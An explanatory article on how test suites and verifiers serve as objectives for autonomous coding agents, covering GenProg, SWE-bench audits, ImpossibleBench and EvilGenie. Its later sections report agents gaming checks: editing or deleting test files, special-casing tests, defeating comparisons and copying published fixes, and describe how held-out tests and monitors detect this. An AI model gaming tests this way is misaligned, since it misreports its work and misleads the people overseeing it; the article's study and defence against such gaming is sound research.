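# Verifiers and test suites as objectives for autonomous coding agents

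## How a test suite becomes an agent's objective

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results without a person approving each step. Developers use these agents to fix reported bugs and add features, and since 2025 a few teams have let them write or translate whole programs in long unattended runs. During these runs, automatic checks rather than a person evaluate each change, and the agent keeps working until the checks pass. The checks therefore define the task in practice. The agent tends to build what they require, while the quality of anything they don't cover depends on how thorough the model is.

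### The parts of the loop

The most common check is a test, which runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite is a set of tests. For a function that sorts numbers, a test might input 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. Software engineers call the source of the expected result the oracle. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies of how researchers judge machine-written fixes. The oracles they list include a check already in the code, a newly written test of the requirement, another program that developers trust, and a human reviewer. Adding tests covers more of the software's behaviour, but it doesn't make the oracle more reliable. A test can also run a line of code without checking whether that line does what it should.

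The specification describes what the software must do. It may be a bug report, a published standard or a paragraph of instructions, and the tests check only some of what it requires. A verifier is any automatic check that accepts or rejects an agent's work, such as a test suite, a compiler, a comparison with another program, a proof checker, or a second model acting as judge.

Most projects run their tests through continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests every proposed change and can block it from the shared code. CI is valuable largely because it catches regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. Regression tests check for these failures, while a test for the bug being fixed, which Wu and colleagues call a reproduction test, fails on the faulty program and passes once the fault is gone. A patch (a set of edits to a program) can pass the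 reproduction test and still break something elsewhere.

The agent harness starts sessions, gives the model instructions and tools, and passes results back to it. The test harness selects tests, runs them and reports the results. In the basic loop, the model edits a file and runs the tests, and the output enters its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The model repeats this until the tests pass or time or money runs out. It may have read the specification at the start, but passing the tests is the only measure of success that ends the loop.

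### Feedback, grade and reward

The same test files can do three different jobs. One is to give the agent feedback while it works. Tests that the agent can run or read at this stage are called visible tests, and it uses their failure messages to decide where to edit next.

Tests supply the grade on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks for comparing agents. Evaluators usually want held-out tests, which they hide from the agent and use only to judge the result. Wu and colleagues centre their audit on this separation and require that both a test's content and its outcome stay hidden until the agent has settled on its final patch. If somebody runs a hidden test on five candidate patches and submits the one that passes, the test was used to choose the patch and no longer gives independent evidence.

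The remaining use of a test suite is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, and each attempt receives a numerical reward, which for coding tasks often depends only on whether the tests passed. Training then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes how the team builds such tasks for its own coding models from changes that developers have already merged into public projects. The team accepts a test script only if it fails on the old code and passes once the reference solution, a known correct change, is applied. The team concedes that this check does not show whether the tests match the instructions.

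A mistake in the tests has different effects depending on how the tests are used. Bad feedback spoils one program, and a bad grade misinforms whoever reads the score. Training on a bad reward changes the model itself, so the mistake also affects later tasks, an effect the Qwen Team went on to measure.

### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier can pass incorrect work (a false accept) or fail correct work (a false reject). A false reject can happen when a test requires exact wording for an error message that the specification doesn't prescribe. Correct solutions vary, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developers' own fix.

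False accepts are harder to notice because the work looks finished. One way to find them is to keep the programs fixed and add tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues expanded a widely used test suite for short functions to 80 times its size. Across 26 models, the largest relative drops in score were between 19 and 29 percent, depending on how many attempts per problem were counted, and the ranking of the models changed. The old ranking had partly reflected which models' wrong programs happened to pass the smaller suite. Jarmak advises treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness.

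How much confidence the hypothesis deserves depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, f the false-accept rate (the share of wrong attempts that pass) and r the false-reject rate (the share of right attempts that fail). Correct attempts that pass then make up p(1 − r) of all attempts, and wrong ones that pass make up (1 − p)f, so that

P(correct | pass) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f)

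Suppose a suite passes 5% of wrong attempts (f = 5%) and rejects no correct ones (r = 0), which would make it good by most standards. On a fairly hard task, with p = 20%, 200 of 1,000 attempts are correct and all of them pass. Of the 800 wrong ones, 40 also pass, so 83% of the 240 passes are correct. On a much harder task, with p = 2%, only 20 attempts are correct and 49 of the 980 wrong ones pass, so only 29% of the passes are correct. The suite's error rates are the same, but wrong attempts now outnumber correct ones 49 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

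To get back to 83% on the harder task, f would have to fall to about 0.4%, roughly a twelfth of what it was. Harder tasks therefore need stricter verifiers, but these are difficult to write because a hard task often has a long specification and correct behaviour that is hard to define. Tests added to catch more faults can also reject valid alternatives, which raises r. In the formula, this does only modest harm. At p = 20%, raising r from zero to 30% lowers the 83% to 78%. It can do more harm in the loop, because an agent with a correct program and a faulty test will keep editing the program.

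f depends as much on which wrong programs the tests check as on the tests themselves. Suppose an agent can't solve a task at all, and each blind attempt has a 5% chance of passing the verifier. If the tests stay the same and the agent makes up to twenty independent attempts, stopping at the first pass, it has a 64% chance of ending with a wrong program that passes. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent may repeat the same mistake, which lowers that probability, or it may read the failure message and aim the next edit at the check, which raises it.

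In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues at IBM (2025) measured how often patches that pass a model's own tests fail hidden tests from the projects' maintainers. They had a model write a patch and a test for each of 449 real issues from Python projects. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first patches passed the model's own test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The other 220 issues went into a loop that revised the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. Only 22 of these then passed the model's test, and 14 of the 22 patches (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the corresponding shares were 33.0% and 59.1%.

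One of their examples concerns Django, a web framework whose administration pages displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The model's test checked only one value, and the revised patch passed it by converting everything to JSON and showing an empty placeholder whenever conversion failed. The hidden tests included a value that could not be converted to JSON and that the page should have displayed unchanged.

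The jump from 21.8% to 63.6% doesn't measure the effect of search alone, because issues that a model fails at first are harder on average. That means p was also lower, so the formula predicts a worse result even with f unchanged. Twenty-two patches is also a small sample, and both models are old. Still, hiding the test and telling Claude only whether it had passed did not solve the problem, since 13 of the 18 patches that then passed were wrong. The model had also written the tests itself, and Wu and colleagues warn that such a test can contain the same misreading that produced the broken patch.

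Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This happens to test suites because people write them with the programs and mistakes people ordinarily produce in mind, and among such programs, those that pass are mostly correct. A search for a program that passes also reaches incorrect programs that pass, and it will select one of those if it is easier to find than a correct program. On SpecBench, a benchmark with visible and held-out tests for whole programs, a search can select a worse program because it scores higher.

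Reward hacking usually means obtaining the verifier's approval without doing what the task intends. Authors differ on whether it must be deliberate. The Qwen Team reserve the term for active exploitation, such as fetching the known fix from the internet, and treat wrong solutions that pass because of gaps in test coverage as ordinary false accepts. They also call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. That may be true of training that continues as the model gets stronger, but it is too strong a claim for a single job by a fixed model, where the search can find the right program first, as it did for 179 of the 229 first patches in the IBM study.

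### An early case: automated program repair

Automated program repair used test suites as objectives before language models did. In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers in the field built systems that patch faulty programs by trying edits until the tests pass. GenProg, a prominent example, used an evolutionary search. It started from a C program and a suite with at least one failing test, and it concentrated its edits on the statements that test executed. Each edit deleted a statement, or inserted or substituted one copied from elsewhere in the same program. Patches that passed more tests were more likely to be combined and altered further, in populations of 40 over at most ten generations. The search stopped at the first patch that passed every test.

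In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran the repair tool GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported repairs for 55 defects, at $7.32 of computing time each. They wrote that developers would have to inspect the patches, and acknowledged that they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches themselves.

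Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) inspected the 414 patches in GenProg's published results for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They applied each patch, ran the patched program on the test suite's own inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches produced the correct outputs. The other 304 had failed tests they were supposed to pass, and errors in the software that checked the patches had hidden these failures.

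For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it ended normally, and did not check the image. The test script for PHP, a programming language, is itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched version of the language. A patch could therefore affect the script that tested it, and a patch that made the script crash in a particular way counted as a pass.

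Of the 110 patches that really passed, 5 were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 defects. Repairing the harness raised the share of correct patches among the accepted ones from 1.2% to 4.5%. The remaining errors lay in the tests themselves. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature removed the failure without breaking any other test. In libtiff, a safety check against oversized numbers fired when it shouldn't. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

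To see how little GenProg's evolutionary search was contributing, the same researchers built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

Qi and colleagues corrected the harness and added tests that exposed the bad patches. GenProg then produced 13 more patches, all wrong, and after two more tests it produced none. In the formula, f had fallen but p was close to zero, because the edits available to GenProg probably did not include a correct fix for most of these defects, so no verifier could have selected one.

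*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined two later systems with richer sets of edits. According to the summary by Wu and colleagues, these systems could reach more correct patches, but wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered the correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a system accepted one of the first patches to pass, widening the search could reduce the number of correct repairs it found.

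These suites had served their projects well enough before. Qi and colleagues argue that human developers can work with tests that cover little because they know the program more broadly and want the patch to be right, though Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice programmers' patches also overfitted the tests. GenProg had no other source of information about what anyone wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes about the results. Asked to repair a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list. When the score depended on matching files of correct outputs, one candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every candidate. A limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever. GenProg had no intent, so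 these cases count as reward hacking only if the term doesn't require it.

Language-model agents have since replaced such systems, but the problem remains. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a bug in how a charting library copies a data series. Claude wrote a patch that passes all the library developers' tests, but it adds a special case for the empty series in the failing test and leaves the faulty copying method in place.

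## SWE-bench: grading agents with maintainers' tests

GenProg had to satisfy tests that developers had written for their own projects. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, grades language-model agents with the same kind of tests. AI companies came to report SWE-bench scores when they launched major models. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss changes.

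### From merged change to task

Each task is based on a problem that people have already fixed. A user described the problem in an issue, and a developer responded with a pull request, a proposed change containing the fix and usually some new or edited tests. The project's maintainers then reviewed and merged it. SWE-bench gives the agent the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, keeps the developer's fix as the reference solution, and uses the project's tests to grade the agent's work.

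Running the tests with and without the reference solution sorts them into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests pass only with the reference solution, as a reproduction test should, while pass-to-pass tests pass both times and catch regressions. The agent sees neither group. After it submits a patch, a script applies it, runs the tests and reads the results from the log. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a model's score is the share of tasks it resolves. Every task starts from a fresh copy of the project, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier work. Newer benchmarks made from long series of changes do require this.

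In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and OpenAI dropped those with vague descriptions or overly specific tests. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, plus private sets. A Pro task requires changing or adding an average of nine functions and 146 lines, compared with two functions and 14 lines in Verified, according to *SWE-Proof* (2026). Bug fixes make up 87% of Verified and 47% of Pro, according to *One to More, More to One* (2026). New features leave more choices open than bug fixes do, so Pro's task descriptions include added requirements and interfaces.

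### A name the issue never mentions

One task in Verified comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws class diagrams. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a class's constructor takes the argument `a: str = None`, and the user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`. An agent's fix could read the hint when pyreverse inspects the class or later, when it draws the diagram. The agent could put the new code in a helper function with any name, or write no helper.

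The developer who fixed the problem added a helper called `get_annotation` to one of pyreverse's existing files. The test file imports that function by name. If the function doesn't exist, Python raises an error while loading the file, and none of its tests run. A patch without the function therefore fails, even if it draws exactly the diagram the user wanted. The issue doesn't mention `get_annotation`, and the agent can't see the tests, so it has to guess the name or remember it from training.

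The import was reasonable when the developer wrote it, because the function and its tests arrived in the same pull request. Such tests are written to check one particular change, and they are unreliable for grading others. They can depend on details that another correct fix doesn't share, and they can miss mistakes that the original developer had no reason to expect.

### Correct patches that fail

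OpenAI describes the Pylint task in its audit of Verified, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

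In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in Pylint. In another 18.8%, they checked for behavior that the task description left out. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, had resolved three issues with the same function. The task description came from only one of those issues, but the tests covered all three, so models often failed even though they had fixed the problem they were given. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

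The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample. The sample consisted of tasks that models often fail, and unfair tests cause failures, so tasks with unfair tests are overrepresented in it. Wu and colleagues make the same objection and say that estimating a rate for the full benchmark would require a representative sample. If the engineers judged correctly, at least 82 of Verified's 500 tasks (16.4%) were faulty. o3 regularly passed the other 362, so their tests can be satisfied, but they may be too lenient.

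*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of the same benchmark by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found far fewer false rejects. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to about 19%). The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR checked whether the tests had rejected a correct patch among these 31, many of which were probably wrong anyway. The maintainers also applied the standard for merging code, which a working patch can fail to meet.

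Unfairly strict tests are easier to pass for a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the issue did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then probed models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

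OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the best public score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and OpenAI had carried out a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. This time an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks, using the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents with access to each project investigated them repeatedly and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

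This figure describes the whole public set, but it could be too low because it leaves out any faults in the 445 unflagged tasks. It also combines both kinds of error. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

OpenAI conducted both audits, and a company whose models fail a test has an interest in showing that the test is at fault. The outside evidence on Pro is more limited but consistent with OpenAI's findings. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audited the full set and judged 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous issues or tests that required exact class names. OpenAI's lower count is about 23% if tasks with overly lenient tests are excluded.

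A more demanding check covers SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in much the same way. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two language models audited 2,265 tasks. They could call a test too strict only after writing an alternative fix and running it to show that it failed the test. They judged the tests too strict in 1,091 tasks (48%), and the researchers then added the missing requirement to the description or removed the task so that it would not mislead a model in training. A language model still decided whether each alternative fix was reasonable, and the two models disagreed about 128 of the 1,091 tasks. The 48% is the share of tasks where at least one reasonable fix fails. It differs from the false-reject rate r in the earlier formula because most correct attempts at those tasks may still pass.

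### Wrong patches that pass

Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, has a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. Someone filed an issue because it failed when values were missing. The test for the fix used data with values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the test but would fail on data with a value missing only from x.

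In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. They ran each new test on the reference solution and on patches that agents had submitted to the public rankings. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had passed, 169 in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that overlaps with Verified. After the correction, the two leading agents on Verified at the time were tied at 53.6%.

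Weak tests explain only part of the 345 wrong passes, because the script that reads the test log also made mistakes. When Django printed a test's name on one line and its description on the next, the script could record the description as the name and fail to track the test. Repairing the script exposed 79 wrong passes in Verified without any new tests, while the new tests found 92. The same kind of fault in the test harness had affected GenProg's early results.

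SWE-bench also runs only the tests associated with an issue, not all of the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three agents that had passed on Verified. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. The study then generated inputs that made 260 patches behave differently from the reference solution. A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because the issue was too vague to settle which behaviour was right, a problem that more testing would not solve.

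The largest estimate of false accepts comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They used GPT-5 to write tests for each task, including tests for lines near the fix that the existing suite never ran. They then had the model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed these tests, and wrote more tests to reject those patches. Testing the lines that the existing suite never ran raised the number of tasks where the new tests rejected at least one agent's patch only from 190 to 198, whereas the tests written to reject the wrong patches raised it to 251.

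The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.78%) from the 30 leading agents on Verified at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points on Verified and 16.5 on a sample of 150 tasks from Pro, the harder benchmark, so Pro's tests were no better.

The top agent's scores also allow a rough estimate of f, the share of wrong attempts that pass. If the strengthened tests are right and the original ones rejected no correct patches, 62.2% of the agent's patches were correct and 37.8% were wrong. Wrong patches that passed the original tests made up 16.6% of all patches, so f was about 44%, compared with 5% in the first section's worked example. If the original tests also rejected some correct patches, fewer patches were wrong and f was higher.

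These results depend on the strengthened tests, and the model that wrote those tests could see the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* describes a manual review of all 500 tasks, which found 53 where the new tests had copied peculiarities of the reference solution. The researchers corrected these tests before reporting the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers sorted by type of error, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

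The paper's leading example shows how hard it is to tell a faulty patch from an unfair test. A Django issue called for a new way of passing the database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches don't. All 25 passed the original test, which used a text password, but fail the new one, which uses a password of another type. The patches would fail on a numeric password, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords, so this test too arguably requires something the agents were never told.

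False accepts and false rejects can partly cancel in a total score without making it accurate, because they occur on different tasks and favour different agents. For example, strict tests help a model that has memorized the original fix, while lenient tests help one that writes hasty patches.

### What maintainers would merge

Tests leave out much of what a maintainer considers before accepting a change. In the main part of METR's study, four active maintainers of three projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. For the main comparison, they decided whether they would merge patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

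Merge decisions vary, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

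Only some of these were false accepts in the sense used so far. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, which a better test suite could have caught. They rejected others for quality problems that the tests were never meant to check, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. An agent working towards the tests alone could improve its test results in the same way without producing much more code that a project would accept.

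The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and suggests that better instructions might close much of it. The newest model in the study is also a year old.

### Scores when the known fix is out of reach

Every SWE-bench task has a published fix, which an agent with access to the internet or the project's later history may find and copy. The copied patch is usually correct and might satisfy someone who only wanted the bug fixed, but the score is then a misleading measure of programming ability.

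Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding models, measured how much this matters. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared a standard harness with a strict one that removes the project's history and blocks internet access except for installing packages. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. SWE-bench Multilingual is a version of the benchmark with several programming languages, and "max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much the model reasons.

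| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Multilingual | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 |

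The gap was under one point for Opus 4.6 on both benchmarks and much larger for Opus 4.8. A second model read the records of Opus 4.8's attempts on Pro and classed 63% of the successful ones, or about 55% of all tasks, as having retrieved the fix. Yet the score fell by only 14 points under the strict harness. If the losses all came from tasks where Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix, it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving it.

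The gap doesn't measure only copying, because blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer would legitimately use. Jain notes that the size of the gap also changes with the instructions the agent receives. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, although its model had the largest drop on Pro. Cursor's copies of the task environments predated the SWE-bench maintainers' removal of later history from them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

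*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tries to repair the benchmark instead. It calls a task valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails, which would put f and r at zero. An automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers rewrote descriptions to match the tests and added tests for stated requirements, repeating the audit until about 700 tasks passed. Two further audits then compared the instructions with the tests and examined failed attempts by four agents. These audits flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers repaired 68, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged. The final set has 642 tasks. Over the whole project, engineers repaired or removed 480 of the original 731. Only about 30 tasks had failed the earlier audit, so well over 100 of the 157 later repaired or discarded must have passed it.

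## ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the specification

Some SWE-bench tests contradict the task description by accident, and finding them takes an audit. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such contradictions deliberately by altering the tests of existing tasks so that no correct program could pass. They then counted how often agents passed anyway. A pass on one of these tasks shows that the agent followed the tests instead of its written instructions.

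### Two ways to make a task impossible

ImpossibleBench uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests, producing two versions of every task.

Suppose the specification asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and one test checks that "banana" gives 3. In the one-off version, that test expects 4 instead. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and another test expects 4 for the same word. A function with an ordinary bug might pass the one-off version, but no function that always gives the same answer for the same word can pass the conflicting version. The agent can pass that version only by changing the tests or writing code that gets around them.

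The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent's work passes the tests, and the ideal score is 0%. As long as the agent doesn't change the altered tests, they reject every correct program, so the false-reject rate r in the earlier formula is 100%. Any program that passes them is therefore wrong, and nobody has to inspect patches by hand to find out. The cheating rate measures only the effect of wrong tests, not missing ones.

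Agents working on the SWE-bench tasks could read and edit the test files. They could submit up to ten times and learned after each submission which tests had failed. The prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found one that was flawed or inconsistent with the documented behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on the reference solution and on an empty patch, and discarded any alteration that either one passed. This check can't catch a broken test file, because every patch fails it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how rewarding misbehaviour in training affects models, reused the benchmark and found that the alteration had broken the test file in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, and that some of these files no longer compiled. An agent usually can't pass such a task by changing the program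 alone, and repairing the file is easier to defend than reversing a test. The original rates may therefore understate cheating by models that work around tests in the program and overstate it by models that edit the tests.

### Rates by model and task

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models from 2025. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the conflicting tasks, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3, and the average over all eight models was 38%. The models cheated far less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off tasks (2.9%).

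Models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes three of the eight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported the research. Within SWE-bench, agents cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task an agent needs more of its time to understand the project, even to find a shortcut.

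The models also differed in how they passed. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got over 79% of their passes by editing the tests. OpenAI's models did this too, but also wrote code that recognised the test, gave different answers to the same input on different calls, or interfered with the comparison. Claude Opus 4 sorted the attempts into these categories, so the shares depend on its judgement.

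### What the protections achieve and what they cost

Zhong and colleagues then varied the prompt, the agent's access to the tests and the ways a session could end. They also ran the original, solvable tasks to see how much each change reduced ordinary performance.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of loosest (contest problems, conflicting tests) | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% | No significant difference |
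| Hidden tests (SWE-bench) | Close to zero for all models | Lower scores |
| Read-only tests (SWE-bench) | Especially effective for Claude Opus 4.1 | Recovers the performance lost by hiding tests |
| One submission instead of up to ten (SWE-bench, conflicting tests) | Average: 38% to 33% | Average: 83% to 80% |
| Option to stop and report (SWE-bench, conflicting tests) | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; much less effect on Opus 4.1 | Relatively small drop |

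The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, although no solution to these problems could do both. Another prompt left out the request to pass the tests, yet GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the problems. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop, explain what was wrong with the test and not shape the code around it. Wording made much less difference on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one, and Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and 55%. Strict wording has almost no downside, so there is little reason to leave it out, but it doesn't prevent cheating reliably.

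Hiding the tests works because the agent doesn't know what it would have to cheat on. It also removes the failure messages that help with honest work, and the agent has to guess details such as the function name in the Pylint task. With read-only access, the agent still gets the messages, and the researchers restored the original test files before scoring. An agent therefore can't pass by editing the tests, but it can still write a special case into the program.

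The option to stop had such a large effect on OpenAI's models partly because, without it, the harness treated a correct program as another failed submission and sent the agent back to work, even though the prompt told agents to stop at a flawed test. The ICLR submission of *ImpossibleBench* describes a Django task in which the tests required one value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 built the feature correctly, noted the contradiction, said it would leave the tests alone and submitted its code, which scored zero. After five failed attempts with correct code, it wrote a workaround that defeated the comparison.

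The new option let an agent end the session at once by submitting a set phrase that asked for human intervention. Its drawback is presumably that some agents misjudge a sound test and give up on a task they could have solved. A long unattended run that ends only when the tests pass has the same flaw as the original harness, and an option to stop and ask for help is easy to add if somebody will read the reports.

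### Detecting cheating on solvable tasks

When an agent can solve a task honestly, passing the tests doesn't show whether it did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, the tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit everything. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents, watched for edits to the test files, and had language models judge the finished solutions. They then reviewed by hand the cases that any of these methods had flagged.

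They ran three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents rarely wrote expected answers directly into the program. Codex did so on 0.7% of them, Claude Code on 2.1% and Gemini CLI on none. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, Codex did so on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a very small sample, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

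Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a rare case. Three more heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, also passed the held-out tests. The researchers drew the held-out tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so both had the same gaps. Monitoring for test edits flagged only Gemini CLI, which deleted test files on five occasions after passing and once edited the test script even though its solution was correct.

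GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with sound tests it raised one false alarm and missed no known case, so Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little. That comparison favours the judges somewhat, because the reviewers looked mainly at submissions that a judge or another method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. A case that every method missed would probably not appear in the count. The researchers still see held-out tests as a useful first filter that takes little compute, because no program with hard-coded answers passed all of them on the problems with sound tests. The gap between visible and held-out results may also be more informative for whole programs, where SpecBench measures it.

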